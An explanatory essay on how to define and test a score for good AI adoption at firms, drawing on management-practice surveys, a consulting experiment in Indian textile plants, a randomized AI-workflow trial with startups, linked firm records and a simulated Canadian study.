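AI can make money for a firm's owners at its customers' expense. Suppose an insurer normally pays $10 million a month in valid claims, and its new model wrongly rejects 1% of them by value. If those customers give up, the insurer saves $100,000 a month. That saving would appear as a gain from AI in its accounts and in a ranking of firms by net gain, although the insurer owed the money to its customers.

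One response is to combine everyone's gains and losses into a single score. In the insurer's case, the customers' loss would cancel the owners' gain, leaving only the cost of the model. This works for money that moves from one group to another, but it's much harder to put a money value on a lost career or a wait that is a week shorter, and people will disagree about how much each group should count. Reporting profit, pay and employment, and prices and complaints separately would at least show who gained and who lost. An investor might look only at profit, but a government deciding which firms' practices to promote would have good reason to look at all of these measures.

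## How a definition could be tested

A government that promotes the practices of high-scoring firms needs to know that the score means something. A score for good AI adoption should pass five tests:

1. Two assessors who study a firm separately give it similar scores.
2. The score predicts later gains in firms that played no part in building it.
3. Raising a firm's score causes gains.
4. A firm can't easily raise its score without doing anything useful.
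5. The score still works after better AI models come out.

AI spending does well on the first test because two accountants with the same receipts should reach much the same total, but it could still fail the other four.

Disagreement between assessors also makes the second test harder to pass. If their errors are random, then:

measured correlation = true correlation × √(correlation between two assessors' scores)

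Suppose the true correlation between good adoption and later productivity growth is 0.4, and two assessors' scores correlate at 0.5. Researchers would then measure a correlation of only 0.28.

The second test uses new firms because a useless score can look good by chance. Suppose researchers ask 200 firms about 40 AI practices, none of which has any effect. At the usual 5% significance level, about two practices will appear linked to higher productivity. A score built from those two would fit the same 200 firms well but probably fail in the next 200.

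The third test needs an experiment or something close to one, because high-scoring firms usually differ from others in many ways. For the fourth test, researchers could tell a random half of firms that their scores will be published. If those firms' scores rise but their results don't, the score is easy to game, as token counts are. For the fifth, they could score firms just before a major model comes out and see whether the scores predict which firms gain from it.

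### Scoring management without telling the managers

Economists once had a similar problem with management. They suspected that some firms were better run than others but had no consistent way to measure it. *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices across Firms and Countries* (Bloom and Van Reenen, 2007) scored 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the US, the UK, France and Germany on 18 practices, each from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and averaged the scores for each firm. For example, a firm that systematically tracks its performance would score higher than one that hardly measures it.

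Neither the managers nor the interviewers knew the facts most likely to bias the scores. Managers agreed to a confidential talk about their experiences and didn't know that anyone was scoring their answers. Interviewers didn't know how well the firm was doing, so they couldn't score it more generously because it was profitable.

Interviewers also asked open questions, according to the World Management Survey's *WMS Methodology*. Almost any manager would say yes to "Do you track production?", but "How do you track production?" requires a description. A second interviewer listened silently and scored the same answers. At some firms, a different interviewer also questioned another manager at another plant, and Bloom and Van Reenen found that the two plants' scores were strongly correlated.

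They then matched the scores with company accounts. Firms with higher scores were more productive and more profitable, grew faster and were more likely to survive. Bloom, Dorgan and colleagues (2007), in *Management Practice & Productivity*, found the same link among more than 4,000 manufacturers in Europe, the US and Asia. Most of those firms can't have been among the original 732, so the management score comes close to passing the second test. But the accounts mostly show how firms were doing at about the time of the interview, and a stricter test would use only later results.

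A link between better practices and better performance doesn't show that the practices cause the performance. For instance, family firms that passed control to the eldest son had especially low scores, but such a firm might perform badly because the son is a poor chief executive, whatever its factory managers do.

### The experiment in Indian textile firms

In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013) tested the causal effect of management directly by giving free management consulting to randomly chosen textile plants in India. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India* reports a sample of 17 firms, while an early policy brief, Bloom (2011), reports 20 firms with about 300 employees each.

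Consultants first diagnosed the problems at every plant. They then spent four months helping the treatment plants fix them, while the control plants received only the diagnosis. Productivity at the treatment plants rose by 17% in the first year, and within three years their owners had opened more plants.

The research centre Innovation Growth Lab reports that quality defects fell by about a third, inventory fell by about a sixth, and output rose by 9.4%. Annual profit rose by about $325,000. The consultants said the work would normally have cost about $250,000, so it would have paid for itself within a year even at full price.

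The control plants typically did not adopt the more complex practices, such as daily quality meetings, even though consultants had told them what was wrong. If the same is true of AI adoption, sending a firm its score and a list of weaknesses may change little unless someone also helps it act on them.

The experiment is strong evidence that this kind of management advice raised productivity in these firms. It doesn't show that each of the 18 practices in the original survey has an effect, or that a one-point rise in the score corresponds to the same productivity gain in every industry.

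### What carries over to AI

An AI version could copy most of the interview method. The questionnaire in *Measuring AI Leadership* asks people to rate practices at their own workplace, and an enthusiast may rate the same workplace higher than a sceptic does. An interviewer could instead ask a manager to describe the last AI tool the firm stopped using and how it decided to stop. A manager who has never tested a tool would find it hard to invent a convincing answer on the spot.

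It would be harder to keep interviewers from knowing how successful a firm is, because AI companies advertise their success. It would be better to start with medium-sized insurers or manufacturers that rarely appear in the news. Once investors or governments use the score, managers will know what the interview is for and can prepare, so researchers might have to keep the questions private and change them regularly.

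A bigger difference is that there is less experience to guide the decision about what earns a 5. Bloom and Van Reenen developed their management survey with a consultancy and could draw on long experience of methods such as lean manufacturing, which Western firms resisted at first but later widely accepted. Nobody has comparable experience with AI, and it isn't known, for example, whether a central AI team works better than letting each department choose its own tools.

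The right practices may also differ between firms. Bloom and Van Reenen point out that rigorous staff appraisals bring less benefit where workers are unskilled and do similar jobs. Similarly, detailed testing could be essential for a model used to pay insurance claims but unnecessary for one used to suggest names for paint colours. Assessors may therefore have to score whether a practice suits its purpose, which would probably make them disagree more often.

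An AI score could also be measuring ordinary good management. A well-run firm tracks its performance and corrects mistakes, and is likely to do the same with AI. Researchers could check by scoring each firm on management as well. If the AI score predicts nothing beyond what the management score predicts, the firm might as well improve its management in general.

### Showing startups how others reorganized

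The AI experiment closest to the Indian one is described in *Mapping AI into Production*. Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning ran it with 515 startups in an online accelerator, a short training programme for new companies, at the business school INSEAD.

Every startup received AI tools and technical training. Nielsen's *Redesigning Workflows for AI* puts the value of the credits and tools at about $25,000 per startup and the median team size at four. The startups also attended a weekly one-hour workshop, where the 260 control startups studied general business methods, such as how to test an idea on customers, while the 255 treated startups studied how other companies had reorganized around AI.

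One of the case studies was FazeShift, which collects payments from companies' customers. The usual process had eight steps, in which clerks moved data between spreadsheets, accounting software and bank websites. FazeShift had AI do all eight steps and people handle the exceptions.

The researchers had registered their plan, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025), on the day the training began. The table compares their results with that plan. A primary outcome is one of the main results a study sets out to measure.

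| Outcome | Treated startups compared with control | Role in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| AI uses found | 8.8 compared with 6.1, or 44% more | Primary |
| Gaining paying customers | 11 percentage points more likely | Part of a primary index |
| Tasks completed | 12% more | Secondary |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high | Secondary |
| Outside capital wanted | 39.5% less | Secondary |
| Demand for labour | No change | Secondary |

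The startups were randomly assigned to workshops, so the results are much better evidence of causation than a comparison of firms that chose their own approach. According to Buteau's *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, only 1.6% of the startups dropped out, about equally in both groups.

The revenue figure overstates what a typical startup should expect, because the gains were largest among the top tenth of startups. Suppose each group has 100 startups, and 90 of them earn $1,000 each. The other ten earn $20,000 each in the control group and $46,000 each in the treated group. Average revenue is then $2,900 in the control group and $5,500 in the treated group, or 1.9 times as high, even though 90% of treated startups gained nothing. The real gains were less concentrated at the top than in this example.

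It is also unclear which part of the workshops worked. According to the registered plan, the workshops encouraged founders to put AI into their products as well as into their own work. If a startup earned more because customers wanted an AI product, the experiment provides less evidence about reorganizing production.

### Is the number of AI uses a good score?

The study also estimates that each additional AI use raised revenue by 26%. Treated startups found 2.7 more uses, which at that rate would multiply revenue by about 1.9 (1.26 to the power of 2.7) and account for the entire gain. The estimate would be too high if the workshops also helped in other ways, perhaps by persuading founders to charge for a service earlier.

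Counting uses does fairly well on agreement between assessors. Founders reported their uses each week, two people independently checked whether each one was valid and new, and a third settled disagreements. But a valid use can still be trivial. In *The Mapping Problem*, a blog post written with AI assistance, thinkingaides points to one entry in which a startup used AI to draft answers for an accelerator application, and also notes that the study didn't measure the quality of the startups' output.

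A ranking by number of uses would therefore be easy to game. Founders in the experiment had little reason to inflate their lists, but a manager whose bonus depended on the count could quickly list 20 uses like that one.

### From startups to established firms

*Startups given examples of AI workflows found more uses for the technology* (Nordqvist, 2026) warns against treating its results as a forecast for established businesses. A team of four can change how it works in a weekend, but an insurer with 4,000 employees may need to rewrite contracts, retrain staff and connect the AI to a claims system from the 1990s.

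Older plants also lost the most in the factory study, and the MIT Sloan account of it mentions long-standing routines, layers of hierarchy and old computer systems. Startups have few of these to disrupt. The Indian textile firms were also established businesses, and a diagnosis alone wasn't enough to change their more complex practices. The startups changed after a few hours of examples. An established firm may need months of practical help to get a similar result, and its productivity could fall first.

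Another limit is the study's short length, which Buteau puts at ten weeks. The researchers planned to check which startups were still operating six months after the programme, but their paper came out in March 2026, before that date. The Indian study shows the value of waiting, since the new plants opened over three years.

I expect the direction of the effect to hold more generally than its size. Even these small, technically trained teams didn't find many of the best uses for AI by themselves, and a large firm with hundreds of processes probably has more to search through.

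An established firm could test this itself. An insurer with 40 branches could give all of them the same AI tools and help 20 of them, chosen at random, to reorganize as well. After one year and after three, it could compare how long the two groups take to settle claims, what it costs them and how many errors they make. *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (2026), which measured how using AI in seven workflows affected an online retailer's revenue, shows that experiments inside an existing company are practical. Results from one insurer wouldn't establish a general rule, but repeating the experiment at ten insurers would be a first step towards one.

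### Linking records on the same firms

Experiments are expensive, so researchers also want to learn more from existing records. Each kind of record lacks something that another contains.

| Record | What it would add | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Tax or census records | Sales, purchases, wages and employment | They arrive late, and access is restricted |
| Receipts | What the firm paid for AI, and when | A payments company has only its own customers |
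| Usage records | How many staff use AI, how much and with which models | Competing providers each hold a part |
| Surveys | Training, changed processes and in-house AI | Firms report on themselves |

If researchers had all four for the same firms, they could compare each firm's tokens per employee with its later output per worker. They could also distinguish a firm that retrained its staff from one that had the same AI bill but didn't. And they could follow the 515 startups for years through their tax returns, without relying on founders to answer more surveys.

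Statistical agencies already link some of these records. McElheran, Li and Brynjolfsson (2023) used a survey of 850,000 American firms linked to official data on employment and revenue. Adding receipts and usage records is harder, partly because few firms would appear in every source. Suppose a country has one million firms. If 10% answer the survey, 2% use a particular payments company and 10% buy from a particular AI provider, only about 200 would appear in all three sources, assuming that being in one doesn't make a firm more or less likely to be in another. An agency could get a larger sample by sending its survey to the payments company's customers, though those firms aren't typical.

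Privacy is another obstacle. Companies would have to agree to share their data or be required to by law. A firm's token use could reveal a secret project to a competitor. Agencies deal with similar risks by keeping linked data in secure facilities and checking every result before it leaves, which makes the work slow and expensive.

Linked records can also hide differences between uses of AI. Castellacci lists a German study in which researchers combined survey data on four AI methods and five areas of use into a single index. A camera that inspects products and a chatbot could then raise a firm's score in the same way. Even perfect records wouldn't solve the problem of selection, though they would make it easier to compare firms that were alike before they adopted AI.

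### A planned test of diminishing returns

In *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?*, Agyekum (2026) proposes using linked Canadian records to test whether productivity gains level off as firms become more exposed to AI or use it more. If they do, ranking firms by how much AI they use will be a poor guide to which of the heaviest users gain most.

All the estimates in the paper come from simulated data. Agyekum generated 20,000 firms, chose how AI affected them, and checked whether the method could recover that effect. The results are therefore not evidence of how much AI has helped real Canadian firms.

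The method starts with a firm's workforce before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Researchers have scored occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do, and a firm's exposure is the average of its workers' scores, weighted by wages. If a travel agency pays 70% of its wages to booking staff with a score of 0.6 and 30% to drivers with a score of 0.1, its exposure is 0.45. The agency hired those staff before ChatGPT came out, so its exposure can't be a result of later success with AI.

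The next step is to compare how productivity changed after 2022 at more and less exposed firms in the same industry. If returns diminish, extra exposure should affect productivity more below the median level of exposure than above it.

In the simulated data, one standard deviation more exposure raised productivity by about 1.9% below the median and 0.4% above it. The method estimated 1.4% and 0.4%, so it detected the diminishing returns but understated them. It also found diminishing returns in 28 of 30 smaller simulations. All of these simulations had diminishing returns built in, so they don't show how often the method would wrongly find them when each extra bit of exposure helps equally.

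The exercise revealed a fault in one check before anyone had used confidential data. The check, which looks for firms that were already on different paths before ChatGPT, gave a false alarm in 6 of 30 simulations, when one or two would be normal. Agyekum plans to replace it with a more reliable version.

Agyekum also intends to register the hypotheses and tests before looking at the real results, so a disappointing answer will be hard to explain away. The plan has limits that simulation can't fix. Exposure measures what AI could do at a firm, but a highly exposed firm may hardly use it. A separate comparison will use survey answers to compare adopters that have one or two AI applications with those that have three or more, but the survey doesn't follow the same firms each time.

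The Canadian files also contain no AI receipts or usage logs, so researchers can't use them to test a ranking by spending or tokens. Asking the surveyed firms for permission to add both would be a cheap way to start, even if only a few hundred agreed.
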